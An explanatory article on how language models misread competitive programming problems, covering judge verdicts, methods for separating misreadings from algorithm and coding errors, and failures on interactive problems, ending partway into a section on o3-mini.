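# How language models misread competitive programming problems

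## Contest problems and what it means to misread one

In competitive programming, people, and lately language models, write short programs to solve set problems in a limited time. The best-known events are the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students. Websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder hold rounds all year. Each problem is about a page of text, and an automatic judge checks whether a program solves it. A language model may fail because it finds no workable method or makes a mistake in the code. It may also misread the problem, which means it gets one of the rules wrong and writes a program that correctly solves a different problem. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because the judge rejects all of these programs alike.

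### The parts of a problem

Contest problems have a fairly fixed layout. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) collects 83 of them from ICPC regional contests and examinations at the National University of Singapore. Each has a statement in ordinary language, time and memory limits, descriptions of the input and output formats, and one or more sample tests, which are example inputs with their correct outputs. The statement usually presents its rules through a story.

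In an invented example, a gardener has n flower beds in a row, each with some number of tulips. She has water for at most k beds, and she may not water two neighbouring beds. The task is to find the largest number of tulips she can water. The input gives n and k on one line and the tulip counts on the next, and the output is a single number. There are up to 200,000 beds with up to a billion tulips each, and the program must finish within two seconds. The only sample test has four beds, k = 2 and the counts 5, 1, 1, 5. Its answer is 10, because she waters the two beds at the ends.

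The gardener is decoration, but everything else in the problem constrains the solution. Even this toy problem has half a dozen details to get right, and real problems have more. In *ELABORATION*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compiled the requirements and specifications of 8,320 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, drafting the notes with a language model and then checking them by hand. Easy problems averaged about eight notes and difficult ones about twelve.

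### How the judge works

A contestant submits source code. The judge compiles it, runs it on hidden tests (inputs the contestant does not see), and returns a verdict. Accepted means the program gave correct output on every test within the time and memory limits. Wrong Answer means some output was incorrect. Time Limit Exceeded and Memory Limit Exceeded mean the program went over that limit, Runtime Error means it crashed, and Compile Error means the code failed to compile and so never ran.

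Contests turn these results into scores in different ways. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two large ones do it. At the ICPC World Finals, a team gets credit for a problem only when a submission passes all the hidden tests, and every rejected submission before that adds 20 minutes to the team's penalty time. The IOI divides each 100-point problem into subtasks with different input limits, and a contestant gets the points for each subtask whose tests the program passes.

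Subtasks can make a misreading hard to tell apart from a slow solution. Suppose one subtask of the tulip problem has k = n, so that the gardener never runs out of water. A program that ignores k earns full marks on that subtask and fails the others, and on the scoreboard it looks just like a correct program that is too slow for all but the small inputs.

### Three stages, and where a misreading belongs

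Before submitting anything, a solver has to understand the rules, devise an algorithm and write the code. An attempt can go wrong at any of these stages, and the tulip problem can illustrate how the errors differ.

Suppose a model gets the rules right but writes a program that always waters the fullest bed still allowed. On the counts 4, 5, 4 with k = 2, the program waters the middle bed and stops at 5, when the two outer beds would have given 8. The model might instead write a program that builds a table with an entry for every bed and every number of beds watered so far. This gives correct answers, but the table can have tens of billions of entries, far too many to fill in two seconds. Both are algorithm errors, because the model read the rules correctly but chose a method that does not solve the problem or is too slow for the limits.

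Even if the method is good and fast, keeping the running total in a 32-bit integer is an implementation error. Such an integer can hold a little over two billion, and three full beds are enough to overflow it.

Finally, suppose that the model overlooks k. The problem then becomes a textbook exercise, which a short loop along the row can solve by tracking the best total with and without the current bed. The model's program solves this exercise correctly and prints the right answer, 10, on the sample test. But on a hidden test with the counts 3, 1, 3 and k = 1, it prints 6 when the answer is 3. The model has solved a substituted problem, which has no limit on water, instead of the posed problem, which is the one in the statement.

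A model misreads a problem when it misunderstands a rule given in the statement and so works on a different problem. Some papers call this "instruction misinterpretation" or "problem misunderstanding". The statement of the tulip problem, for example, gives a limit of 200,000 beds. A model that takes the limit to be 2,000 has misread the problem, but one that understands the limit and cannot think of a fast enough method has made an algorithm error.

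Researchers divide the process of solving a problem differently. Yang and colleagues count four stages, the last of which is debugging. They include it because in their experiments a person (or a model playing one) helps the language model through each stage in turn. It adds little to a classification of failures, since the errors being debugged were made in earlier stages. Their comprehension stage also covers more than reading. At that stage, the helper may hint that the solution must run in O(n log n) time, meaning that its running time may grow only slightly faster than the size of the input. In the tulip problem, a contestant would have to work that out from the number of beds and the two-second time limit. Hadhoud and colleagues divide an attempt only into problem solving and implementation. Their problem-solving stage includes both understanding the problem and devising a solution,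 although their scheme for grading written plans scores understanding separately. So a percentage for "comprehension" or "problem solving" in one paper may not cover the same failures as a percentage for misreading in another.

### The forms a misreading takes

A model can misread a problem by changing a rule. In the tulip problem, it might take the ban on watering neighbouring beds to mean that at least two dry beds must lie between any two watered ones. The sample test does not expose this mistake, because the end beds have exactly two beds between them.

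It can miss a rule, as with the forgotten k.

A misreading can add a rule that the statement does not contain, such as treating the first and last beds in the row as neighbours. On the sample, the program would then print 6 instead of 10, so a solver who ran it would know at once that something was wrong.

A model can also take a term in the wrong sense. If a problem asks for the longest increasing subsequence of a list, the solver may skip elements, and a model that takes "subsequence" to mean an unbroken stretch will solve a different problem. This error could be classed as a changed rule, but it is treated separately here because the model may take every sentence of the statement into account and still misunderstand a single word.

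Hadhoud and colleagues use a similar grading scheme, which records whether a plan gets crucial details of the task wrong, whether it omits any, and how much misleading content it adds. They also give a real example of an added rule, from a plan by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for a 2025 examination problem named *Chained Maimai Slides*. The problem statement defines a chain as a continuous sequence of slides that ends at the button where it began. The model wrote that the selected slides must form a graph in which every button has as many slides coming in as going out. Hadhoud and colleagues found no such overall condition in the problem, and the added condition ruled out valid solutions.

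The case also shows how similar a misreading can be to a reasoning mistake. A model may misread the statement as containing a condition, or it may read the rules correctly and wrongly deduce the condition from them. Both errors can produce the same program, so telling them apart requires a procedure and usually evidence beyond the code.

### Why contest problems suit the study of misreading

A contest statement has to be complete, because hundreds of strangers will work from it and the judge will test every solution against the same rules. When a model's plan conflicts with the statement, a reader can usually point to the sentence it contradicts. Everyday software requests leave a lot unsaid. If a client asks for a list of customers "sorted by name" and the programmer sorts by first name, it isn't clear that anyone misread the request.

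After a contest, the organisers often publish editorials that explain how to solve each problem. Every problem in the collection of Hadhoud and colleagues comes with a gold editorial, written by the problem's setter or tester, so a reader who suspects a misreading can check it against an explanation from someone who knows what the problem was meant to be. Automatic checking of programs also makes it easy to collect thousands of failures.

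Misreadings can be hard to identify because both statements and tests can be faulty. A model that follows a faulty statement exactly will appear to have misread it. When Ficek and colleagues assembled 22,000 problems for training, they ran known solutions and model-written ones against each problem's tests, partly to find malformed statements, and discarded problems with inconsistent verdicts. Faulty tests can hide a misreading. If no hidden test of the tulip problem had a k small enough to affect the answer, a program that ignores k would pass. Hadhoud and colleagues used the complete official tests to avoid this problem. Not every problem Yang and colleagues used came with test cases, so they generated some with GPT-4o and checked them by hand.

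Human contestants also misread problems, sometimes for an hour before a teammate rereads the statement. Unlike models in most benchmarks, they can ask the organisers for clarification. The organisers may reply only that the statement already covers the point, but even that sends the contestant back to the text. Hadhoud and colleagues gave each model a single attempt and nobody to ask.

### What a pass rate leaves out

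Most benchmarks report the share of problems that a model solves, often as pass@1, the share solved on the first submission. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 67.5% on the 83 problems used by Hadhoud and colleagues. It failed 27 problems, but the score doesn't show how many of those failures came from misreading.

Giving the model the gold editorial raised the figure to 83.1%, a gain of 13 problems. Hadhoud and colleagues reasonably read such gains as a measure of how far models fall short in problem solving, as opposed to coding. But an editorial also clarifies the problem itself. A model that had overlooked k would see it again in the explanation of the method. The editorial may therefore have corrected a misreading in some of those 13 problems, and the experiment cannot distinguish these from problems where the model lacked the right idea.

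Training can use equally coarse information. Ficek and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The reward was 1 for a program that got full credit and 0 for any other, so a program that correctly solved the wrong problem got the same reward as one that crashed.

### How strong the models are

By the second half of 2026, the strongest systems were beating the best human contestants. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, an OpenAI system built on a model comparable to GPT-5.6 solved all five algorithm problems, including two that no human finalist solved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In August, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems in an unofficial live run; the best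 human score was 498.27, according to Ficek and colleagues. Google reported a Codeforces rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February, according to the Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026). At the most recent ICPC World Finals, in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

These models may still misread problems, because the scores are for whole systems that make many attempts. In the IOI run, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC produced up to 1,800 candidate programs for a problem over five rounds, submitted at most 50, and used the scores from each round to guide the next. An earlier version of the model averaged 304 points on the IOI 2025 problems with one program per problem, and 502 after five such rounds. OpenAI's ICPC system needed only one submission for eleven of the twelve problems, but one model chose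 which of the generated solutions to submit, according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad that Willison quotes. Systems like these can discard a program based on a misreading, and the final score won't show that the misreading occurred.

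## Telling a misreading from a wrong algorithm or a coding error

An investigator can often work out why a program failed by comparing its output on small inputs with the output of two other programs, one that solves the posed problem and one that solves the problem the submission appears to be solving. The procedure below is a synthesis, not a published protocol, but its main tool, the brute-force solver, is common in contests. In reviewing earlier work, Dong and Shigida note in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) that language models with terminal access sometimes write such solvers to check their faster programs.

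### Comparing a submission with two solvers

A brute-force solver tries every possible answer and keeps those that satisfy the rules. In the tulip problem with ten beds, there are 1,024 ways to choose which beds to water. The solver goes through them all, discards any choice that has neighbouring beds or more than k beds, and prints the largest total that remains. With 200,000 beds it would never finish, but it is so simple that it is easy to get right. The procedure has four steps:

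1. List the rules of the posed problem and write a brute-force solver for them. Check it on the sample tests and, if possible, against the program in the editorial.
2. Write down the rules that the submission seems to obey, using its code, any notes that came with it and its wrong outputs.
3. Write a brute-force solver for those rules.
4. Run all three programs on every small input, or on a few thousand random ones, and record where they disagree.

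The model that wrote the submission should not write the solver for the posed problem. If it overlooked k once, it will probably do so again, and its two programs will then produce the same output.

If a model has misread a problem, its submission should always agree with the solver for the substituted problem and sometimes disagree with the solver for the posed one. This evidence is stronger when the two solvers give different answers on more of the test inputs. With four tulip beds, the gardener can never water more than two, so k affects the answer only when it is less than 2. Tests where k is 2 or more add no evidence, however many are run.

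The match also means little if the investigator has tailored the substituted rules to the program. Any program is correct under some set of rules, because its own behavior can be restated as rules. For example, the faulty tulip program always waters the fullest bed still allowed, so it would match a rule to water the fullest bed first. But the statement asks for the largest total, and nobody could misread any sentence in it as that rule. The substituted rules should be a plausible misreading of the statement, and they should also predict the program's output on inputs that the investigator didn't use to guess them.

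If the submission agrees with neither solver, it probably has an algorithm or implementation error, although the investigator may have guessed the wrong misreading. For example, the fullest-bed program prints 5 instead of 8 on the counts 4, 5, 4. Forgetting k cannot explain this output, because the answer is 8 with or without the limit on water. But a solver who thought that two dry beds must lie between watered ones would also print 5. The counts 3, 1, 2 distinguish the two explanations, because the fullest-bed program prints 5 and the solver with the wrong spacing rule prints 3.

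A submission may instead agree with the posed solver on every small input. It then probably follows most of the rules and fails only at full size, because it is too slow, uses too much memory or misreads a limit. It helps to include extreme values in some of the small inputs. With k = 3, for example, five beds of a billion tulips each are enough to expose a total that overflows a 32-bit integer.

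### A worked example

*Wonderful Sticks*, problem 2096A on Codeforces, opened a round held on 19 April 2025. It is among the easiest problems on the site, with a difficulty rating of 800 and about 20,600 solvers. The task is to arrange n sticks, with lengths from 1 to n, in a row according to a string of n − 1 signs. Each sign specifies whether the next stick must be shorter ("<") or longer (">") than all previous sticks.

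The Codeforces editorial works backwards from the end of the row. The last sign compares the last stick with all the others, so that stick must be either the shortest or the longest. The same argument then applies to the stick before it, and so on to the front, so each string of signs has exactly one right answer. With three sticks and the signs "longer, shorter", the last stick must have length 1 and the second must be longer than the first, so the answer is 2, 3, 1.

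Suppose a solver thinks each sign compares a stick only with the one just before it. It would also accept 1, 3, 2, because 2 is shorter than 3. That arrangement is wrong under the problem's actual rule, because 2 is not shorter than 1.

A simple program for the neighbour-only problem fills the row from left to right. If the next stick must be longer, it puts down the shortest stick left, and if the next must be shorter, it puts down the longest. With three sticks, the comparison gives the following results:

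| Signs | Posed rule accepts | Neighbour-only rule accepts | Left-to-right program prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| shorter, shorter | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| shorter, longer | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 or 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| longer, shorter | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 2 or 2, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| longer, longer | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The program always satisfies the neighbour-only rule, but it satisfies the posed rule in only two of the four cases. A longer row of five sticks allows 16 strings of signs, and the program is right only for the two strings whose signs are all the same. If the first sign is "longer", for example, the program starts with the stick of length 1, so no later stick can be shorter than all those before it. All 14 wrong answers would be valid under one small change to the rule, which is good evidence that the program solves the neighbour-only problem.

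A different program based on the same misreading would pass. Suppose the solver gives the first stick a provisional length of 0. For each "longer" it uses one more than the highest number so far, and for each "shorter" one less than the lowest, only to avoid using a length twice. At the end it shifts all the numbers so that the smallest is 1. For "longer, shorter" this gives 0, 1, −1, which becomes 2, 3, 1 after the shift. Every stick is longer or shorter than all the previous ones, so the program is correct on every input, even though the solver never meant to ensure this.

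Hadhoud and colleagues call correct understanding a strict prerequisite in competitive programming because an error at that stage invalidates everything that follows. This is usually true, but in the stick problem a lucky choice of method made a misreading harmless. A study that examines only rejected programs will miss such cases.

The signs are also easy to reverse. Between two numbers, "<" normally means that the one on the right is larger, but here it means that the next stick is shorter. A contestant called the signs "anti-intuitive" in a comment on the round's announcement (SanguineChameleon, 2025). Someone who reversed them would answer 2, 1, 3 in the example above, and would be wrong on every input with two or more sticks. Dong and Shigida report an agent that misunderstood the signs in this problem, but they do not say how the agent interpreted them.

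### Cases that the comparison cannot settle

Running the programs shows which rules a submission follows, but not how the solver arrived at them. Someone might read the stick rule correctly and then reason that a stick longer than its neighbour must be longer than everything before it. This false lemma, a mistaken intermediate claim on which the method depends, is easy to believe because it holds when all the signs are the same. A solver who relies on it has made an algorithm error, but may write exactly the same left-to-right program as one who misread the rule.

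One way to tell them apart is to ask the solver whether 1, 3, 2 is a valid arrangement for "longer, shorter". A solver who misread the rule should say yes, and one who trusted the false lemma should check the arrangement against the rule and say no. A language model's answer is weaker evidence, since the question may prompt it to reread the statement and get the rule right this time. Unless something the model wrote before the program shows which error it made, it is better to leave the case undecided.

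A coding error can also look like a misreading. A programmer who understands the two signs but swaps them while typing produces the same program as someone who mixed them up while reading.

A misread limit can be hard to tell from a failure to find a faster algorithm. Suppose the tulip problem allows 200,000 beds, and the model's program takes time proportional to the square of the number of beds. The model may have misread the limit as 2,000, or it may have read it correctly and found nothing faster. Running the program can't distinguish these explanations, because in both cases it would succeed on inputs of up to 2,000 beds and be too slow for 200,000. The code may contain a clue, such as an array with room for only 2,005 beds. A comment in which the model works out the running time for 2,000 beds would be better evidence. The editorial for the stick problem gives a quadratic method and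 then a linear version of it, and only the limits in the statement determine whether the quadratic one is fast enough.

To check for a misread output format, it helps to convert the output to the required format before comparing it with the correct answer. Suppose a program for the stick problem prints the position of each length instead of the length at each position. For "longer, shorter" it would print 3, 1, 2, because the stick of length 1 is third, the stick of length 2 is first and the stick of length 3 is second. Someone who reversed the signs and compared only neighbours could print the same numbers, so you can't identify the mistake from a single output. But if turning positions back into lengths gives the right answer on every input, the method is sound and the fault is in what the program prints. Printing positions every time suggests a misreading, though mixing up two arrays could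 have the same effect. A missing space between two numbers is almost certainly a bug.

People also misread input formats. During its Tenka1 Programmer Beginner Contest, AtCoder posted a notice that the first integer in the input was the number of integers to follow, not one of the integers to be arranged. A program that treated the count as data might fail even if its sorting was correct.

A single program can also contain both a misreading and a bug. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) found programs with several errors, such as a misunderstood requirement and a failure to handle boundary conditions. Its annotators corrected each program by hand until it was accepted, then put the suspected errors back step by step to see which caused failures. They counted each confirmed error in its own category.

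A tulip program might ignore k and also keep its total in a 32-bit integer. With small tulip counts it agrees with the solver for the problem without k, but with counts near a billion it can disagree with both solvers. Switching to 64-bit integers makes it agree with the solver without k on all inputs, so the misreading is the only error left. The misreading is harder to repair, because a short loop that ignores k cannot be patched into a fast program that accounts for it. The whole algorithm has to be replaced, which leaves hardly any of the original code in which to restore a fault. Correcting and restoring code therefore works better for local bugs than for misreadings that shaped the entire program.

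### Reasoning traces, restatements and sample tests

Many models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. If this reasoning trace contains a sentence such as "each stick only has to be longer than the one before it", the investigator has direct evidence that the model misread the problem before it wrote the program. But the model may try several readings in a long trace and drop most of them, so the investigator has to check that the code uses the wrong reading. The trace may also not mention the rule in question, or the provider may show only a summary of it. A correct statement of the rule doesn't rule out a misreading either, because the program may follow something else.

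A model's own explanation of the problem, written before it plans a solution, can also help identify a misreading. Yang and colleagues checked such explanations from 13 models, using OpenAI's o1-mini to compare them with the dataset's annotated clarifications and requirements. o1-mini checked the choice of algorithm separately, against summaries of known solutions. Asking for the explanation first is useful because it records what the model understood before the model can make an algorithm error.

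A restatement can still hide a misreading or suggest one that didn't happen. A model can repeat "shorter than all previous sticks" word for word and then write code that compares neighbours. It can also leave k out of a short summary but handle it correctly in the program. Asking for the summary may itself prevent a misreading, because it makes the model go over the rules again. Working through a small example is better evidence of understanding than a paraphrase. A model that rejects 1, 3, 2 for "longer, shorter" and explains why has shown that it can apply the rule, though it may still fail to do so when writing the program.

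A failure on the sample tests shows that a program is wrong, but not whether the cause is a misreading, a wrong algorithm or a coding error. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini failed the sample tests in 45 more cases than human submissions did, across 125 annotated problems. Human contestants usually run the samples before they submit, so that habit may explain the gap as much as any difference in reading does. The wrong output is more informative than the failure alone. If a program for a problem about tulip beds prints 6 on the sample instead of 10, the investigator can check whether treating the first and last beds as neighbours produces the 6.

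Passing some of the samples can reinforce a misreading. In *Wonderful Lightbulbs*, from the same round as the stick problem, one move switches four bulbs, two in one column and two in the next, with the second pair one row lower. A contestant who commented on the Codeforces editorial had imagined a plus shape instead, and their solution passed two of the four sample tests. The contestant at first argued that most of the submitted solutions were wrong, but admitted the next morning to misreading the question. Under the post by SanguineChameleon, another contestant reported picturing a similar shape.

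### When the statement is at fault

A model may also read its text correctly and fail because the text is unclear or damaged. The organisers of Codeforces contest 2189 apologised in their editorial for the English statement of problem B, in which a frog jumps forward but some jumps also set it back. According to one commenter, the statement became clear only after it was changed to specify that these were the b-th jump, the 2b-th jump and so on. Before that change, a solver could understandably have thought the setback happened only once, at the b-th jump.

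When a statement allows two readings, contestants often use the sample tests to choose between them. A commenter on a post by FairyWinx complained of having to "bend the statement to fit the test cases". A model that picks the unintended reading has overlooked evidence in the samples but has not contradicted a stated rule, so it makes sense to label the statement ambiguous and leave the case out of any count of misreadings. The number of people who misread a statement is only a rough guide to whether the wording is at fault. At least two people misread the lightbulb problem, but Codeforces lists more than 5,600 who solved it.

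Statements can also lose information on their way into a dataset. Under the editorial for the stick problem, one reader reported seeing the codes "\lt" and "\gt" in place of the < and > signs, and wondered whether the browser was the cause. Anyone who knows the notation can still read those codes, but other damage is harder to notice. If the exponent in 10⁵ loses its raised position, the limit becomes 105, and a slow algorithm looks fast enough. A model that then submits one will appear to have missed the limit. A figure that contains part of a rule may also be lost when only the text is copied.

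Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took several precautions against this when they assembled 456 problems from ICPC contests, informatics olympiads and similar events for *AetherCode*. Most of the statements were PDF files. The team converted them to Markdown, with formulas in LaTeX, and proofread every one by hand. They left out problems that depended on images.

They also checked the tests, because some older datasets contain inputs that violate the problem's limits, which make even correct programs fail. They gathered more than 30,000 human-written solutions, including at least five correct and twenty incorrect for each problem. They improved the tests until every correct solution passed and every incorrect one failed.

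That check does not test the converted statements, though, because the people who wrote the solutions had read the originals. If the conversion dropped a rule, their programs would pass and fail as before, but a model given the damaged text would seem to have misread the problem. Proofreading guards against this, and an investigator who suspects a misreading should compare the text the model received with the original statement.

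## What judge verdicts reveal, and why interactive problems are a special case

Verdicts are the easiest evidence to collect on why programs fail, because the judge returns one for every submission. But most misreadings produce verdicts that a wrong algorithm could also produce. Interactive problems, in which a program has to request its data from the judge, are a partial exception.

### Counting verdicts

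Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, on 315 Codeforces problems. There were 15 problems for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty levels. Each model had one attempt per problem, in Python, under each of two prompts. One prompt asked only for code. The other used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning first, here as a detailed plan and a mathematical proof.

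With the code-only prompt, GPT-4o solved 145 problems and Claude 196. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o solved only 116 and Claude 200. The remaining attempts under that second prompt failed as follows:

| Verdict | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong Answer | 183 | 80 |
| Compile Error | 6 | 31 |
| Runtime Error | 10 | 3 |
| Time Limit Exceeded | 0 | 1 |
| All failures | 199 | 115 |

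Wrong Answer verdicts make up 92% of GPT-4o's failures and 70% of Claude's. Jha and Jha conclude that the bottleneck is "strictly algorithmic correctness" and that better code formatters and compiler feedback would help little.

The second half of that conclusion holds for GPT-4o, because its programs nearly always ran and a syntax checker could have helped only a few. Claude had a larger share of compile errors, with 31. Jha and Jha attribute these to long proofs that disrupted the formatting, and some answers also hit the 2,048-token limit. The first half of the conclusion does not follow from the counts. In the tulip problem, a program gets Wrong Answer whether it forgets k (a misreading), always waters the fullest bed (an algorithm error) or stops its loop a bed too early (an implementation error). Jha and Jha did not sort the 183 wrong answers by cause.

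In the same study, GPT-4o's pass rate with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 61.9% on easy problems to 9.5% on hard ones. The model could have lacked the harder algorithms, but it could also have misread more of the rules, since harder problems have more of them, as the notes compiled by Yang and colleagues show.

Jha and Jha also examined some of the code and report that GPT-4o, when told to write a proof, often argued for a faulty greedy method and then implemented it. That would be an algorithm error, though they don't give a count. A plan that began by misstating a rule would also make the program wrong. The second prompt produced a written plan for each problem, so comparing the plans with the problem statements could have shown whether the model had misread the problem or chosen a faulty algorithm.

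The tests limit the study further. Jha and Jha ran each program on at most three public tests, which in their dataset are typically the examples printed in the statement. They acknowledge that a slow program can pass these. So can a program based on a misreading that the examples don't expose, such as the forgotten k. They also required the exact expected output, so a correct program could get Wrong Answer on a problem with several valid answers.

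### How much depends on the judge

The mix of verdicts can be quite different with full tests. In *Code Generation with Small Language Models*, Souza, Gheyi and colleagues (2025) submitted Python programs by five small open models to Codeforces, three for each of 280 problems. Wrong Answer was again the most common error verdict, but 39.3% of the submissions by Google's Gemma 3 12B exceeded the time limit. They also examined the incorrect programs by Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, the best of the five, and found that some failed because of small mistakes, such as in handling an edge case or setting a variable's initial value. So at least some rejections aren't caused by a misread rule or a wrong algorithm.

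Studies also differ in which verdict they record when a program fails in several ways. Hadhoud and colleagues report the first failure during judging. Jha and Jha report the worst failure, and they rank a timeout as worse than a wrong answer. A tulip program that ignores k and is also too slow might print a wrong total on the first test and run out of time on the third. Hadhoud and colleagues would record this as Wrong Answer, while Jha and Jha would record it as Time Limit Exceeded.

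Nor do all misreadings end up under Wrong Answer. A model that misreads a limit may write a program that times out, and one that misreads the input format may write a program that crashes. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tested twelve models on pairs of similar problems, one much harder to solve exactly than the other, such as colouring a graph with three colours or with two. They found five causes behind Wrong Answer:

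- a misread constraint
- a greedy or approximate method where the problem needs an exact one
- a mishandled edge case
- a violated output format
- a wrong decision about whether any solution exists

Sayeedi and colleagues don't report what share each cause accounts for. They attribute 27.1% of crashes to misread input formats, but they infer this from the types of error that Python raised. One of those types, IndexError, also occurs whenever a program tries to read past the end of a list, so the figure probably includes ordinary bugs. It may also be high because they had a model rewrite the problem statements to make them harder.

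### How interactive problems work

In an ordinary contest problem, the program reads all its input and then prints an answer. In an interactive problem, the program has to request part of the data from the judge. MikeMirzayanov's 2016 guide on Codeforces explains the format with a guessing game. The judge hides a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000. The program prints a guess, and the judge replies "<" if the hidden number is smaller than the guess and ">=" otherwise. After at most 25 guesses, the program must print an exclamation mark and the number. Halving the range with each guess takes about 20 guesses.

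The replies come from an interactor, a program the organisers write for the problem. It receives what the contestant's program prints and sends back the replies as input. Each program spends much of its time waiting for the other.

Suppose a model mistakes the guessing game for an ordinary problem with the number in the input. Its program starts by trying to read the number, but the interactor is waiting for a guess and has sent nothing. Both programs wait until the judge ends the run. Codeforces has a separate verdict for this, Idleness Limit Exceeded. Wrong Answer wouldn't show which rule the model had got wrong, but an idleness verdict at least shows that communication with the judge failed.

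Some judges give a stalled program the same verdict as a slow one. According to ICPC's *Addendum to Judging Notes* (2024), a program that tries to read more than the judge can currently provide gets Time Limit Exceeded. A program that skips the questions and prints a guess at once doesn't stall, and gets Wrong Answer instead.

### Idle programs in InteractBench

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, collected 322 interactive problems, 220 of them from Codeforces and the rest from ICPC contests, the IOI and AtCoder. They built an interactor for each that runs on their own machines. To check it, they used 15 accepted and 15 rejected human submissions per problem, plus 15 programs into which they had put faults, and required the interactor to reach the right result on every one. They then tested 16 model configurations, taking ten C++ programs per problem from each. The prompt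 told the model in capitals that the problem was interactive, and to flush its output after every query. (Programs often hold printed text in a buffer, and flushing sends it on at once.)

Each failed run got one of eight labels. Five are the familiar compile error, runtime error, time limit, memory limit and wrong answer. The other three are idleness, protocol error (a message in the wrong form) and too many queries. When a run fit several labels, compilation, runtime, resource and idle failures took precedence, followed by protocol errors and then too many queries. Wrong answer therefore covers only programs that followed the protocol but gave a wrong result.

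The table below shows the results for six of the models, all released in 2025. The last four columns are shares of each model's failed runs.

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Idle | Protocol error | Too many queries | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 40.1% | 10.5% | 3.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.4% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.5% | 4.6% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 65.8% |
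| GPT-5.2 | 54.2% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 10.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.4% | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.9% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 1.2% | 12.4% | 8.2% | 50.5% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a far higher idle share than the other 15 configurations, none of which exceeded 9.4%. About three quarters of its programs failed, so roughly 30% of all its programs hung, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.2. GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems than Claude Opus 4.5, whose programs hardly ever hung, so general weakness does not explain the difference.

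Li and colleagues looked at a few of GPT-OSS-120B's programs by hand. In Codeforces problem 2181C, a program may make up to eight queries to the judge. The model's answer explicitly assumed an offline version of the task, and its program began by reading a list of the graph's edges. The judge never sends such a list, so the program hung without making any queries. If the model really thought the edges would be in the input, it fully misread the problem and solved a different one in which the graph is given.

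In problem 1979F, another of the model's programs made 2,868 queries before it hung, so the model had clearly identified the problem as interactive. Li and colleagues suggest that the judge sent a single −1, its signal to stop, and the program tried to read two numbers before checking the first. The model may have missed how the signal works or put two lines of code in the wrong order.

Li and colleagues report that many of GPT-OSS-120B's stalls resembled the first case because the program made no queries, but they don't say how many. A count would help, but it would not show for certain which stalls were the first case, because the interactor also receives nothing when a program prints its first query without flushing it.

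A better test would give the idle programs the hidden data in the format they try to read. Programs that then print correct answers solve the substituted problem. Li and colleagues came close to this test when they gave five configurations, not including GPT-OSS-120B, 150 of the problems with the hidden data supplied at the start. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 51.1% to 76.7%, and wrong answers remained the most common failure for all five.

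### Other reasons a program hangs

The most common advice to contestants about interactive problems is to flush their output. Under MikeMirzayanov's guide, a contestant asks why a three-line Python program hangs, and the reply is that it never flushes its query. Even GPT-5.2 made this mistake, in a problem from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship with several consecutive test cases. Its program printed the first answer without flushing and waited for the next case, while the interactor was still waiting for the answer. The statement includes the rule about flushing, but a model can read the rule correctly and still leave out one flush, so this looks more like an implementation error than a misreading.

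Ready-made code for sending and receiving messages can prevent some of these stalls. When Li and colleagues added such a template to the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate in Python rose from 6.0% to 13.1%. They attribute the gain mainly to fewer low-level input and output failures. However, the version of the model that reasons before answering did slightly worse with the template.

A badly formed query can have the same effect as a missing flush. In a 2022 Codeforces round, the contestant stelkasouridis flushed every line and still got an idleness verdict. Each query in that problem had to give the size of a set and then its members, but the program left out the size. When it queried the set {2, 3}, the interactor read the 2 as the size and the 3 as the first member, then waited for a second member. The contestant may well have misread the query format, but knew that the problem was interactive.

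Misreading the protocol can also lead to other verdicts. In a problem from the 2025 ICPC Chengdu regional, the judge prints "Correct" or "Wrong" after each answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that did not account for that line and parsed it as the start of the next test case. Li and colleagues' system recorded a runtime error. In a Polish contest problem that allowed 300,000 queries, DeepSeek-V3.2's program tried every possible path and made more than a million queries. As with time limits, the model may have overlooked the query limit or found no way to stay within it.

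### The case of o3-mini

An earlier set of idleness verdicts shows that the cause can be far from misreading. *LiveCodeBench Pro* includes 21 interactive problems. When its experts compared o3-mini's failed submissions with human ones, o3-mini's had a spike of Idleness Limit Exceeded verdicts. Most of o3-mini's submissions to interactive problems got that verdict. The general prompt asked for a C++ solution and did not mention interaction, so a model had to learn from the statement that a problem was interactive.

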